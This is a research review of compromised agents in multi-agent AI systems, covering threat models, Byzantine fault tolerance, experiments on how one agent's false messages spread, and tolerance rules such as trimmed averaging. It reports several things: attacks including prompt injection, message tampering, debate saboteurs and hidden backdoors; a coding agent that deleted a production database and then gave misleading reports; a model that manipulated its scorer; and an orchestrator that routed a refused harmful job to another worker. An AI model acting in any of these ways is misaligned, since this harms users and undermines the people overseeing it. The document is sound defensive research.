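# Compromised agents in multi-agent systems: adversarial training, detection and isolation

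## What a compromised agent is

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages or act in a shared environment to do a task. A compromised agent is a member whose behaviour an attacker controls or has altered, by any means. It is dangerous because the agents divide the work. An agent that handles one part of a task must rely on most of what the others report about theirs, since checking everything would mean redoing all their work. One compromised agent can therefore ruin the group's output even if every other agent works as designed.

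Defenders have two broad options. They can build a group that still does its job when a member is compromised, either by training the agents against simulated attackers (adversarial training) or by discarding suspect messages. Or they can identify the compromised member (detection) and cut its influence (isolation).

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classes the problem as "multi-agent security", meaning protection against the attacks that become possible once many agents interact. It defines security as preventing harm to a system, and safety as preventing harm caused by it. A compromised agent involves both, because an attacker harms the agent and the agent then harms the group.

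In early 2025, groups of advanced agents were still described as relatively rare. By December of that year, OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, had a separate list for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list as a response to real incidents and named an incident for six of the ten entries. It named none for the two entries closest to this subject, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication and Cascading Failures. Most of what researchers know about one agent misleading others comes from experiments.

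### Two kinds of system

Some teams of agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means learning from trial, error and reward. In a team of warehouse robots, for example, each robot sees only the aisles near it, and this partial view is its observation, o. Its policy, written π(a | o), gives the probability of each action a after observation o. Once all the robots have acted, the warehouse is in a new state and the whole team receives a single number as its shared reward, such as parcels delivered minus a penalty for collisions. Training adjusts every policy to raise the expected total reward over a run.

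The shared reward also makes the team vulnerable. In ordinary training, all teammates pursue the same goal, so a policy that relies on a teammate's signal gets more reward than one that spends time checking it. If an attacker then replaces one robot's policy π with another policy π′, the other robots continue to rely on its signals.

Groups of language-model agents usually need no joint training. A developer gives each existing model tools, such as search or email, and a role, set by a system prompt that the model reads before anything else. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on such groups, uses a legal team of four agents in which one does research, one analyses the case, one drafts documents and one checks compliance. The agents exchange text, and the group's topology determines which agents receive messages from which others. In a chain of three, the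 middle agent controls everything the last agent learns about the first one's work. In a complete graph, every agent receives messages from all the others.

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model's whole response as one action. This makes it possible to train a group of chat models by reward and to describe it with the same mathematics as the warehouse robots, a partially observable Markov game, in which each agent acts on a partial view and the joint actions change the state. Compromise also takes the same form in both kinds of system, with one agent's rule of behaviour changing while the others' stay the same. Roboticists write this as a change of policy from π to π′, and Kavathekar and colleagues write it as a change of system prompt from p to p + δ, where δ is the attacker's added text.

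### Errors, faults, traitors and eavesdroppers

An honest agent follows its assigned role but may still be wrong, sometimes often. A randomly failing agent is worse, but its errors serve no goal. A compromised agent can choose the errors that do the most damage. If three agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If one of them is replaced by a broken agent that answers at random, the figure rises to 10%. If the replacement is instead a compromised agent that always backs the wrong answer, it rises to 19%. Even 19% is optimistic, because it assumes that the two honest agents vote without first hearing the attacker's arguments.

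*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that most frameworks for groups of language models have treated errors as unintentional. The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. A Byzantine agent is one that the designer assumes could do anything, including giving contradictory answers to different agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) extends the term to agents that follow the protocol but produce wrong answers because of limited ability, and calls these "faulty Byzantine" as opposed to "adversarial Byzantine". Grouping the two makes sense because other agents cannot tell from a single wrong message whether its sender is confused or hostile. Kavathekar and colleagues instead reserve "Byzantine agent" for one that produces inconsistent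 or nonsensical text, which they consider easier to spot than persuasion. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which meaning each paper uses.

From here on, this report uses "Byzantine" in its classical sense. The term describes an assumption that an agent may behave in any way, rather than behaviour that has been observed. A proof that a system tolerates one Byzantine agent covers every behaviour that agent could choose, which no experiment can do. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups of seven language-model agents with between one and six malicious members. The classical bound allows fewer than a third to be malicious, so at most two of the seven. On grade-school mathematics, the groups kept consensus in most topologies with as many as six malicious members. This does not refute the bound, which covers the worst any attacker could do, because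 the experiment tested only particular malicious agents on sums that an honest agent can check alone.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical theory fits language models badly, because it assumes deterministic, verifiable behaviour and a number of traitors fixed in advance. The point about determinism is a strong one, since two healthy machines running the same program on the same input return the same output, so a mismatch proves a fault, whereas two healthy language models often disagree. The number of compromised agents can also grow during a run, as one infects the next. The survey concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of such agents, which seems too strong. As long as the number of traitors stays under the bound, an agreement protocol still ensures that the honest members settle on one answer,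 though it can't ensure that the answer is right if they disagreed to begin with.

An insider is a compromised agent that does harm only through the messages and decisions available to any ordinary member, so it is more limited than a Byzantine agent. It doesn't forge identities or break access rules, so permission and identity checks don't detect it.

Agents can also do harm without an attacker. OWASP's list has an entry called Rogue Agents, which the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), defines in his slides *Agentic Security* as covering "compromised or malicious agents". His example is a coding agent on the Replit platform that invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then gave misleading reports about it. Hammond and colleagues produced a milder case in the laboratory. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 synthetic documents that mentioned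 how certain prompts manipulate language models, and told it to write film reviews that would score as high as possible. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when the instructions said the scorer was another model, and never when they said it was a human. The model is old and the experimenters had planted the knowledge, so the result shows only that such manipulation can happen.

OWASP has practical reasons to put compromised agents and agents with unsafe goals of their own under one heading, since an operator needs to stop a misbehaving agent before knowing why it misbehaves. The two still need separate terms because they require different repairs. An operator can close the entry point through which an agent was compromised and can usually restore a clean copy. Reinstalling an agent that has unsafe goals of its own doesn't remove those goals, and every other copy of the model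 in the group has them too.

The last type of attacker is an outsider who alters messages in transit, known as a man in the middle. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, gave an attacker control over only the messages arriving at one agent, leaving every agent's model and prompt intact. The attack succeeded in more than 40% of cases in every configuration they tried, and in more than 70% in most of them. The victim appears compromised to the other agents, but isolating it would remove a healthy agent and leave the channel compromised. The remedy is for senders to sign their messages cryptographically, so that recipients can detect changes. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that communication between agents typically lacks such authentication. Adding it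 would stop outsiders but not compromised agents, which can still validly sign false messages.

### The threat model

A threat model is a description of what the attacker can do, and a defence that works under one threat model may be worthless under another. The main parts of a threat model are what the attacker controls, what it knows, how many agents it has compromised, whether it adapts, and what it wants.

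An attacker who controls a robot's actions can make it block an aisle, while one who controls only its messages can only mislead. In a language-model agent, the attacker may control the prompt, the memory (stored notes that the agent reads in later tasks) or the weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds). These differ mainly in how long the compromise lasts. An injected prompt may disappear when the session ends, a poisoned memory lasts until somebody deletes it, and altered weights survive both a restart and a memory wipe.

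The threat from compromised agents depends on their number relative to the size of the group and on how the agents are connected. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* uses the F-local model, which caps the number of compromised agents among each honest agent's neighbours at F instead of capping the total. This suits sparse topologies, where each agent receives messages from only a few others. Under the classical bound for unsigned messages, a group of three cannot tolerate even one compromised agent, and a good deal of the experimental work uses three agents.

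| | He and colleagues | Kavathekar and colleagues, single compromised agent | Pan and colleagues, altered-profile test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | messages arriving at one agent | one agent's system prompt, plus added tools | one agent's role description |
| Knows | the task, but not the topology or the models | every agent's role and tools, but not the models' internals | nothing it can use to choose a position: the choice is random |
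| Holds | no agent; one victim | one agent of four | one agent of three |
| Adapts | revises its instructions after each exchange | fixed instructions | fixed description |
| Wants | refusals, or a planted behaviour in the output | a chosen malicious action | a harmful final answer |

The term "adaptive attacker" is often used too loosely. For judging defences, it should mean an attacker that adjusts to the defence, and none of these three tests includes one. The attacker in He and colleagues' work adjusts instead to the conversation, judging after each exchange how far its earlier instructions got.

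The attacker's goal alone can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. He and colleagues tested an AutoGen group with a tree topology on biology questions. The attacker got the group to refuse its task in 93.7% of cases, but got it to alter its answer in a prescribed way in only 40.7%. A refusal is easy to cause, whereas other agents may notice a tampered answer.

### Four test cases

An honest agent can relay a false message. Sotiropoulos sketches a scenario from network defence in which a detection agent raises an alarm over harmless traffic, either by mistake or because someone planted the alert, and honest agents downstream accept it and shut services down. It helps to require a second source before any drastic step and to record where each claim came from, so that a false one can be traced past the relays to its origin. Detection that simply flags any agent spreading falsehoods will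 catch the relays, which may well outnumber the source.

An agent that has no hostile goal but whose model lacks safety training is weak rather than compromised, though an attacker may exploit the weakness. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments by Jones and colleagues in which an adversary split the job of writing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. A detector has no hostile intent to find in such an agent, so the defences are better training or a different model, narrow permissions, and other agents that review its output. *Evo-MARL* (2025) tests review by other agents. An agent prone to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) answers first, and three benign agents then decide in turn whether to agree. The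 test counts only cases in which the first agent has already been jailbroken, so it measures how well the other three resist going along with it.

An agent can also be compromised by reading a web page with hidden instructions and following them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The user's request stays the same, and the attack arrives in material that the agent looks up. The agent is compromised from the moment it begins to serve the attacker's instruction, even though its weights and system prompt are intact. It differs from the sincere relay, which is still trying to do its own job but does it badly because it has false information. Some cases fit both descriptions. In one of He and colleagues' illustrations, the intercepted agent is told, in effect, that the question is risky and that it should not help, which is both a claim and an order. Operators can defend against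 injection by screening what comes in, withholding powerful tools while the agent handles untrusted text, and afterwards clearing its working context and restarting it. Retraining is not relevant unless the page also managed to write something into long-term memory.

The hardest case is an agent that behaves well for a month and then lies. An attacker may have taken over an honest agent on day thirty, or the agent's weights may have contained a hidden trigger (a backdoor) from the start. In the second case, the agent was compromised even while it behaved well. No record of its conduct can show which happened. Hammond and colleagues cite work on encrypted backdoors that escape detection even by someone with full access to the model. Poisoned memory can also have delayed effects. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text was still steering the model's behaviour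 weeks later.

Rewarding agents for good conduct is then a mistake. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* describes an existing scheme, Trusted MultiLLMN, that weights agents' votes by reputation instead of counting them equally. Under such a rule, a patient attacker has the most influence when it turns malicious. This case calls for limits on what any agent may do alone, whatever its record, as well as monitoring for changes in behaviour, checks on where models and updates come from, and logs detailed enough to help undo the damage.

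### How researchers measure the damage

Task accuracy is the share of test cases that the system gets right. Attack success rate is the share in which the final output is what the attacker wanted. Contagion rate is the share of agents that behave unsafely at some point during a run, averaged over runs.

Either of the last two measures, attack success rate and contagion rate, can exceed the other. Pan and colleagues tested three GPT-3.5 agents in a complete graph, one of them with a malicious profile, and found an attack success rate of 0% and a contagion rate of 21.53%. No unsafe behaviour reached the final answer, but if at most one agent per run behaved unsafely, it occurred in about two runs out of three. In a tree of three agents built on an undefended 7-billion-parameter model, with harmful text injected into the messages, attack success on a set of science questions was 37.37% and contagion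 was 22.6%. Attack success can be higher because an attack succeeds completely when only the agent that writes the final answer fails, although just one of the three agents then counts as unsafe. The two rates are easy to mix up. Pan and colleagues' text gives 65.53% as the highest attack success rate among the baselines, but their results table lists that figure as a contagion rate, beside an attack success rate of 34.85%.

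The definition of attack success rate can also depend on the attack. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) defines it as the share of refused queries for one attack and as one minus accuracy for three others. Under the second definition, even mistakes the attacker didn't cause count as successes for the attacker. A group that gets 30% of its questions wrong with no attacker present and 35% wrong under attack would score 35%, although the attack added only five percentage points. The score therefore means little without the same group's accuracy when no attacker is present. Accuracy is also needed because a system that refuses every request never produces a harmful answer, so it would get a perfect score of 0% if the attack success rate counted only harmful answers.

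## How one agent's false messages spread

A compromised agent can harm a group directly, through its own vote or action, or indirectly, by influencing other agents to vote or act wrongly. Designers can contain a single vote by adding voters, and a single action by withholding permissions. Influence is harder to contain because it works through honest agents that are supposed to vote and act.

### The compromised agent's own vote

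If the three agents voting on a yes-or-no question are each right only 70% of the time instead of 90%, with independent errors, then all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more than eight points better than any single agent.

Now let one of the three always vote for the wrong answer. The majority is right only when both honest agents are right, which happens 0.7² = 49% of the time. Either honest agent would do much better alone. Larger groups lose less to a single attacker:

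| Agents in the group | Majority right, all honest | Majority right, one always votes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 49.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 65.2% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 74.4% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.6% |

Even so, the group needs seven members before its majority is again more accurate than one honest agent. These calculations assume honest agents fail on different questions. Copies of the same model tend to fail on the same ones, so adding copies helps less than it does in the table.

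Adding agents to a group doesn't protect it against actions that need no majority. For example, an agent with access to a payment tool can send money without the others' approval.

### Influence on the other agents

A compromised agent's influence can build up from round to round. In a simple model, four agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 10. Three are honest and start at 10, while the fourth is compromised and always reports 0. In each round, every honest agent replaces its estimate with the average of the four latest reports. The honest agents' estimates fall to 7.5 after one round and to 10 × 0.75ᵗ after t rounds, which is about 2.4 after five rounds and 0.56 after ten.

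Averaging once costs the group a quarter of the true value, but averaging repeatedly costs it nearly everything, because the compromised agent never moves and the others keep moving towards it. More honest agents slow the slide without stopping it. With nineteen honest agents and one attacker, the honest estimate is still about 6 after ten rounds, but it is heading for 0 all the same. (Dropping the highest and lowest reports before averaging would keep everyone at 10 in this example. The next section covers when such rules work.)

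The slide also depends on the honest agents discarding their original estimates. If each one instead gives half its weight to its original estimate and half to the group's average, the honest estimate x settles at 8, the solution to x = 5 + 0.375x.

Language-model agents don't literally compute averages, but the averaging model still suggests two things to look for in the experiments: how many rounds of discussion there are and whether the honest agents have evidence of their own. An agent has such evidence if it can redo a sum, but not if it has to rely on another agent's account of what a web page said.

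### Position, structure and timing

In a chain, each agent builds on the previous agent's output, so an early error passes to later agents unless one of them catches it. Suppose each later agent has an independent 30% chance of catching a false claim. A false claim from the first of five agents would then get past the other four 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Under this assumption, an attacker would prefer to control the last agent, because no other agent checks its output.

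The independence assumption makes the chain look more reliable than it is, though. The second agent may have access to the document that the first one misreported, but the third may see only the second's summary, where the false claim looks like any other. An early error also affects every later step that relies on it, including the work of agents that never saw the original claim.

Other topologies have different weak points. Many groups have an orchestrator, a central agent that plans the work and assigns it. A compromised worker can reach the other workers only through the orchestrator, while a compromised orchestrator can reach all of them directly. In a complete graph, where every agent is connected to every other, a compromised agent can message all the others directly, but the honest agents can also compare the messages they receive from each other.

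*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares how well three structures withstand a faulty agent. In the linear structure, agent A passes its work to B, and B passes its work to C. In the flat structure, the agents exchange messages as equals. In the hierarchical structure, A directs B and C, which also exchange messages with each other. The study tested six existing systems on four kinds of task, making an agent faulty either by rewriting its role description or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical structure, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two.

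A plausible reason is that B and C can correct each other while A keeps an overview. But the six systems include few examples of each structure and also differ in their prompts and roles, so structure may not account for the whole gap. The faults were also mistakes rather than attempts to persuade. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huang and colleagues proposed letting agents challenge the messages they receive and adding an agent to inspect and correct messages.

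Arora and colleagues tested harmful user requests rather than compromised agents. They found that centralised systems were less robust when the orchestrator delegated only single steps, such as clicking a button. A worker that receives a whole subtask, such as posting a given text on a website, is more likely to see what the work is for. In one example, the orchestrator recognised the harmful aim, but a worker without that context carried out its step anyway. In another, the orchestrator passed on the full request and one worker refused, so the orchestrator gave the job to a second worker, which completed it. Giving workers little context and reassigning refused jobs would presumably help a compromised orchestrator too.

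Timing also matters. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) attacked teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning in small simulated worlds. Their attacker is an outsider who knows the whole system and alters messages on their way to one agent. One world is a traffic game with up to twenty cars and four intersections, where the cars share everything they observe. Without an attack, the team had 0.14 collisions per run.

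Two of the attacks on this team altered messages in the same way and in about half of the time steps, but differed in how they chose the victim and the moment. One attacked when the difference in expected reward between the victim's best and worst actions was largest, and it caused 15.23 collisions per run. The other used the ratio of the highest to the lowest expected reward instead. It changed the victim's action at every step it attacked but caused only 0.16 collisions per run, because the victim's choice hardly mattered at those moments.

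Standen and colleagues also proposed finding weak points by measuring how sensitive an agent's decision is to each incoming message. This and their other refinements made attacks more effective in half of the thirty scenarios tested. In the large traffic game, how the team communicated mattered more than the attacker's choices. When the cars used a small set of learned signals instead of sharing their observations, every attack caused fewer than one collision per run.

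The section on adversarial training of language-model agents covers two more cases. One is the single unaligned agent that Chen and colleagues (2026) studied. The other is an insider that learned its attack, and its success depended on its position.

### One compromised agent in a team with tools

Kavathekar and colleagues measured how often one compromised agent in a team of four gets a malicious action done. They tested ten models in three arrangements from the AutoGen framework, with fifty cases for each combination. In the first, an orchestrator assigns the work; in the second, the agents take turns in a fixed order; and in the third, each agent decides who goes next.

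The attack succeeded in between 20% and 70% of cases, depending on the model and the arrangement. Averaged over the ten models, the rate was about 44% with an orchestrator and about 47% in each of the other two arrangements. In the same benchmark, indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.4% of cases with an orchestrator and 56.4% with fixed turns. So an orchestrator gave considerable protection against instructions hidden in tool outputs but hardly any against a compromised agent. One likely reason is that a compromised agent already has tools and can use them itself.

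The other agents rarely stopped the attack. The graders recorded no refusals in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement. In most of the failed attacks, the system went along with the malicious task but didn't manage to complete it. That offers little protection, since a more capable model might have succeeded.

These figures are weak evidence of influence, because an attack can succeed through the compromised agent's own action without any honest agent believing a false message. The benchmark also tests colluding agents, which succeeded in less than 20% of cases in all but one combination. They look less dangerous than a single compromised agent partly because of the scoring. Kavathekar and colleagues note that often only one of the colluders completed its malicious task, which lowered the score.

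### A dishonest participant in a debate

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the compromised agent's influence on the others, because it scores only the honest agents. Three agents answer a question separately, then repeatedly see each other's answers and may revise their own, until each has answered five times. The attacker controls one agent through its prompt. The experimenters prepare a plausible wrong answer to each problem, and the compromised agent argues for it briefly and confidently, under the same length limit as the others.

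The main comparison keeps two agents the same and varies the third. It is either another copy of the same model, an honest agent built on a different model, or a compromised agent built on that different model. For the hard mathematics problems the different model was gpt-oss-120b, and for the grade-school problems it was a small model, gemma-2b. The honest agents' accuracy at the end of the debate was as follows:

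| Honest agents and task | Third agent is a copy | Third agent is different and honest | Third agent is different and compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| llama-1b, grade-school mathematics | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

The accuracy of the Llama-3.1-70B agents that faced the attacker fell by half within three rounds, from 43.7% to 34.2%, 24.4% and then 21.6%, before levelling off. This resembles the averaging model in which agents keep giving some weight to their original view.

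The Llama agents seem to have followed the newcomer whether or not it was honest. When they could first revise their answers, they changed them 42.2% of the time with the honest newcomer and 44.2% with the compromised one, compared with 12.3% when the third agent was another copy of Llama. GPT-4.1 changed its answer in about a fifth of cases regardless of the third agent, so it gained less from an honest newcomer and lost almost nothing to a compromised one.

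Nilayam and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion about mixing models. They calculate that adding a different model to a group of Llama agents does more good than harm unless the chance that it is compromised exceeds 98.4%. By that figure, a designer should add a model even if it is almost certainly hostile. But the calculation relies on a flawed measure, the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer. An attacker raised that share only from 89.1% to 90.0%, because nearly all of the Llama agents' few revisions were already bad without one. The number of revisions also rose, which the measure does not capture.

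Mixing models looks less favorable when judged by final accuracy. An honest newcomer adds 29.3 percentage points and a compromised one takes away 20.0, so the break-even probability of compromise is 29.3 / (29.3 + 20.0), or about 59%. For the small models, it drops from 76.5% on the original measure to about 34%. Mixing models may still be worthwhile, since few designers expect a third of their agents to be compromised, but the margin is much smaller than on the original measure.

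A compromised agent can mislead honest agents that run the same model. When one of three Llama agents was compromised, at least one honest agent ended up wrong on 30.8% of the problems that both honest agents had initially got right. The comparable figure when all three agents were honest was 13.6%. With the compromised agent still present, replacing one of the honest Llama agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b agent lowered the rate from 30.8% to 6.1%. Nilayam and colleagues take this as evidence that diversity is a defence, but the drop may partly reflect ability, since the 6.1% covers both honest agents and gpt-oss-120b is probably better at mathematics than Llama.

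GPT-4.1's resistance also depended on the task. When the group included a compromised copy of the model, the same measure rose only from 8.7% to 9.1% on hard mathematics, but from 0.4% to 7.3% on SciBench, a set of science problems.

The quality of the attacker's argument made no consistent difference. When Nilayam and colleagues varied it, the same measure was 7.5% for a bare wrong answer, 5.4% for a confident assertion, 5.8% for a short rationale and 10.0% for an elaborate made-up derivation. They infer that the presence of a committed wrong agent matters more than how well it argues. But they ran this test on GPT-4.1 and hard mathematics, where the standard attack had almost no effect, so varying the argument couldn't reveal much. They also warn that the result may not extend to truly deceptive attacks, because anyone who redoes the mathematics in this test can see the error.

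### Dilution in larger groups

The evidence for dilution, meaning that one attacker has less effect as honest agents are added, goes back to work on cars that share sensor data. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied vehicles that exchange feature maps, the intermediate results of a neural network that processes laser scans. Each vehicle combines the maps it receives with its own to detect nearby objects. The attacker changes its map by an amount too small to notice, and because it knows the network's weights, it can calculate the most harmful change.

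Average precision scores object detection from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without false alarms. With one attacker among two vehicles, the score fell from 82.19 to 7.55. With four vehicles it fell from 89.93 to 52.31, and with six only from 92.94 to 76.18. The attacker's map makes up a smaller part of the combined data when there are more maps.

More attackers did more damage, especially when they planned their changes together. Among six vehicles, three coordinated attackers lowered the score to 35.13, while three working separately lowered it to 51.58. Larger groups scored higher even when half of the vehicles were attackers. The score was 7.55 with one attacker among two vehicles, 28.31 with two among four and 35.13 with three among six.

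Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found something similar in language models. They used exercises from research on human teams, in which a group ranks fifteen items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. The agents discuss the ranking for four rounds and then vote. The researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. Teams of various sizes, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, did only slightly worse than teams without a saboteur.

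These agents clearly didn't just average what they heard, which would have moved a team of four more than two-thirds of the way to the saboteur's ranking in four rounds. Pappu and colleagues suspect that the agents' habit of seeking a compromise dilutes extreme views. The same habit does harm when one member knows more than the rest. Even when told which agent was the expert, the team had an error 81.8% larger than the expert's own on the Moon task and 58.6% larger on the sea task. Larger teams fell further behind their expert.

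Pappu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a team's willingness to compromise and its protection from the saboteur is a guess. On the Moon task, teams that proposed more compromises fell further behind their expert (correlation 0.55). On the sea task, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant, yet those teams withstood the saboteur too. The final vote could explain the result just as well, because it lets the honest agents outvote the saboteur whatever happened in the discussion. With only three runs per condition, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate loss.

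### Why the results disagree

The experiments disagree partly because they measure different routes of harm. Kavathekar and colleagues count actions that the compromised agent may take by itself, which honest agents can't dilute. Nilayam and colleagues measure influence and leave out the attacker's own vote. In Tu and colleagues' work, a vehicle combines the messages once, with no discussion afterward, so the attacker's weight shrinks with group size much as it does in the voting table. The averaging model predicts that when agents keep revising their views in response to one another, a larger group only delays the damage. None of these experiments tests that prediction, which would require large groups of language models and many rounds.

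The honest agents' ability to check claims for themselves probably matters even more. The same kind of attacker halved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B agents, which started at 44%, but had almost no effect on GPT-4.1 agents, which started at 76% on the same problems. The seven-agent groups from the first section, which withstood up to six malicious members on grade-school mathematics, fit this pattern. So do the survival exercises, because a language model already has a fair idea of what is useful in a lifeboat.

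The reassuring results are therefore weaker evidence about most multi-agent systems, because they come from tasks that each agent could attempt alone, whereas most of these systems exist to divide up work. An agent that drafts a contract from another agent's account of the case law has no answer of its own to fall back on. Stronger models may well resist false claims about mathematics better than the models tested, which are all far behind those in use in late 2026, but they will still have this problem unless they also check the sources.

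The debate study and the survival exercises may show the same trade-off, although their results look contradictory. The Llama agents gained a lot from an honest newcomer and lost a lot to a compromised one, while the survival teams made poor use of an expert and lost little to a saboteur. An easily persuaded agent benefits from good advice and suffers from bad advice, unless it can tell them apart. Making agents more stubborn will therefore improve results against an attacker but worsen them in ordinary work, so any claim of robustness should come with a measure of how well the group performs when one member knows something the others don't.

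The attackers also differ in skill. With two vehicles, an attacker that knew the network's weights lowered the detection score to 7.55. An attacker without that knowledge, which trained an imitation of the network on intercepted messages, lowered it only to about 72. The attackers in the language-model experiments were cruder. They followed fixed instructions, and the saboteur in the survival exercises defended the worst possible ranking, an easy lie to notice. A saboteur that argued for a slightly wrong ranking would be harder to spot, but it would also do less damage each time it succeeded. None of these studies measured which approach does more harm overall.

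Tu and colleagues provide the best evidence on aggregation, the rule for combining the agents' contributions, because they changed the rule while keeping the task and the type of attack the same. With one attacker among six vehicles, plain averaging of the feature maps scored 41.77. A more elaborate network that learned how to combine the maps, but still took averages at one step, scored 76.18. Replacing those averages with medians raised the score to 86.30. When nobody attacked, using medians lowered the score by about two points, because a median discards some of what the honest vehicles report.

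## Limiting the damage without identifying the compromised agent

The attacker did less harm when the cars that share sensor data took medians instead of averages, even though no car identified which of the others was sending false data. This is an example of tolerance, which means that a system keeps working while a limited number of its agents send false data, without anyone needing to identify them. Tolerance takes effect immediately and covers accidental faults as well as attacks. However, it requires redundancy, because several agents must have the same information before the honest ones can outweigh a compromised one.

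### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), worked out how much redundancy a group needs when some of its members are traitors. In their problem, one general, the commander, sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants, and they can all communicate only by messenger. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With unsigned messages, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, which means four for one traitor and seven for two.

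Three generals can't cope with one traitor because a loyal lieutenant can't tell whether the traitor is the commander or the other lieutenant. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor, he may have sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages either way, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

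Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant repeats it to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay what they heard, so they end up with the same three versions and reach the same decision.

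Three generals can't cope with one traitor, so six can't cope with two. If six could, three generals could each play the parts of two of them and so cope with one traitor. Settling for rough agreement, such as attack times within ten minutes of each other, doesn't reduce the number of generals needed.

Tolerating more traitors also takes more messages, because the lieutenants have to relay reports of reports. One order takes nine messages with four generals and one traitor, but 3,609 with ten generals and three traitors.

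Unforgeable signatures remove the limit on how many traitors a group can tolerate when relaying a commander's order, so even three generals can cope with one traitor. If a commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants show each other the two orders, see that he is a traitor, and follow a default they agreed beforehand. But signatures don't stop a traitor from lying about what he saw himself. When the generals vote on their own observations, signatures ensure that they all count the same votes, and the liars must still be few enough to be outvoted.

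### Trimming extreme values

The generals' method needs a great many links as well as a great many messages. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, looked for a rule that an agent could follow knowing only what its neighbours send it. Their agents have to agree on a number, as sensors might on a measurement. The rule is called W-MSR, for "weighted mean-subsequence-reduced", and it uses a number F, the most liars that the designer expects among any honest agent's neighbours. In each round, every honest agent does the following:

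1. It collects its neighbours' latest values and compares them with its own.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Of the values below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It moves to a weighted average of the values that remain, including its own.

Suppose F = 1, three honest agents hold 8, 10 and 12, a liar reports 0, and everyone hears everyone else. With equal weights, one round goes like this:

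| Honest agent's value | Values it receives | Values it discards | Its new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 10, 12 | 0 and 12 | (8 + 10) / 2 = 9 |
| 10 | 0, 8, 12 | 0 and 12 | (10 + 8) / 2 = 9 |
| 12 | 0, 8, 10 | 0 | (12 + 8 + 10) / 3 = 10 |

Plain averaging would have moved all three to 7.5, below every honest agent's value. With trimming, they stay between 8 and 12, and they settle on 9 if the liar keeps reporting 0. No false value can push them outside the honest range. If a false value above an agent's own survives the trimming, the agent must have discarded F values at least as high. At most F neighbours lie, and one of them sent the surviving value, so at least one of the discarded values came from an honest neighbour. The same argument applies to false values below the agent's own.

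The liar can still influence the result within the range. The honest agents' average was 10, but they settle on 9, and they would settle on 11 if the liar reported 20. A less extreme lie can move them further from 10. If the liar reports 8 in every round, they settle at about 8.83, because in the first round the agent that already holds 8 does not discard the lie.

Agents that trim also discard honest values, so they need more links than agents that average. For example, suppose eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. One group starts at 0 and the other at 10. With F = 1, every agent discards its partner's value, so the groups never agree, although every agent is honest. This network is well connected by the usual measure, since four agents would have to fail before it split.

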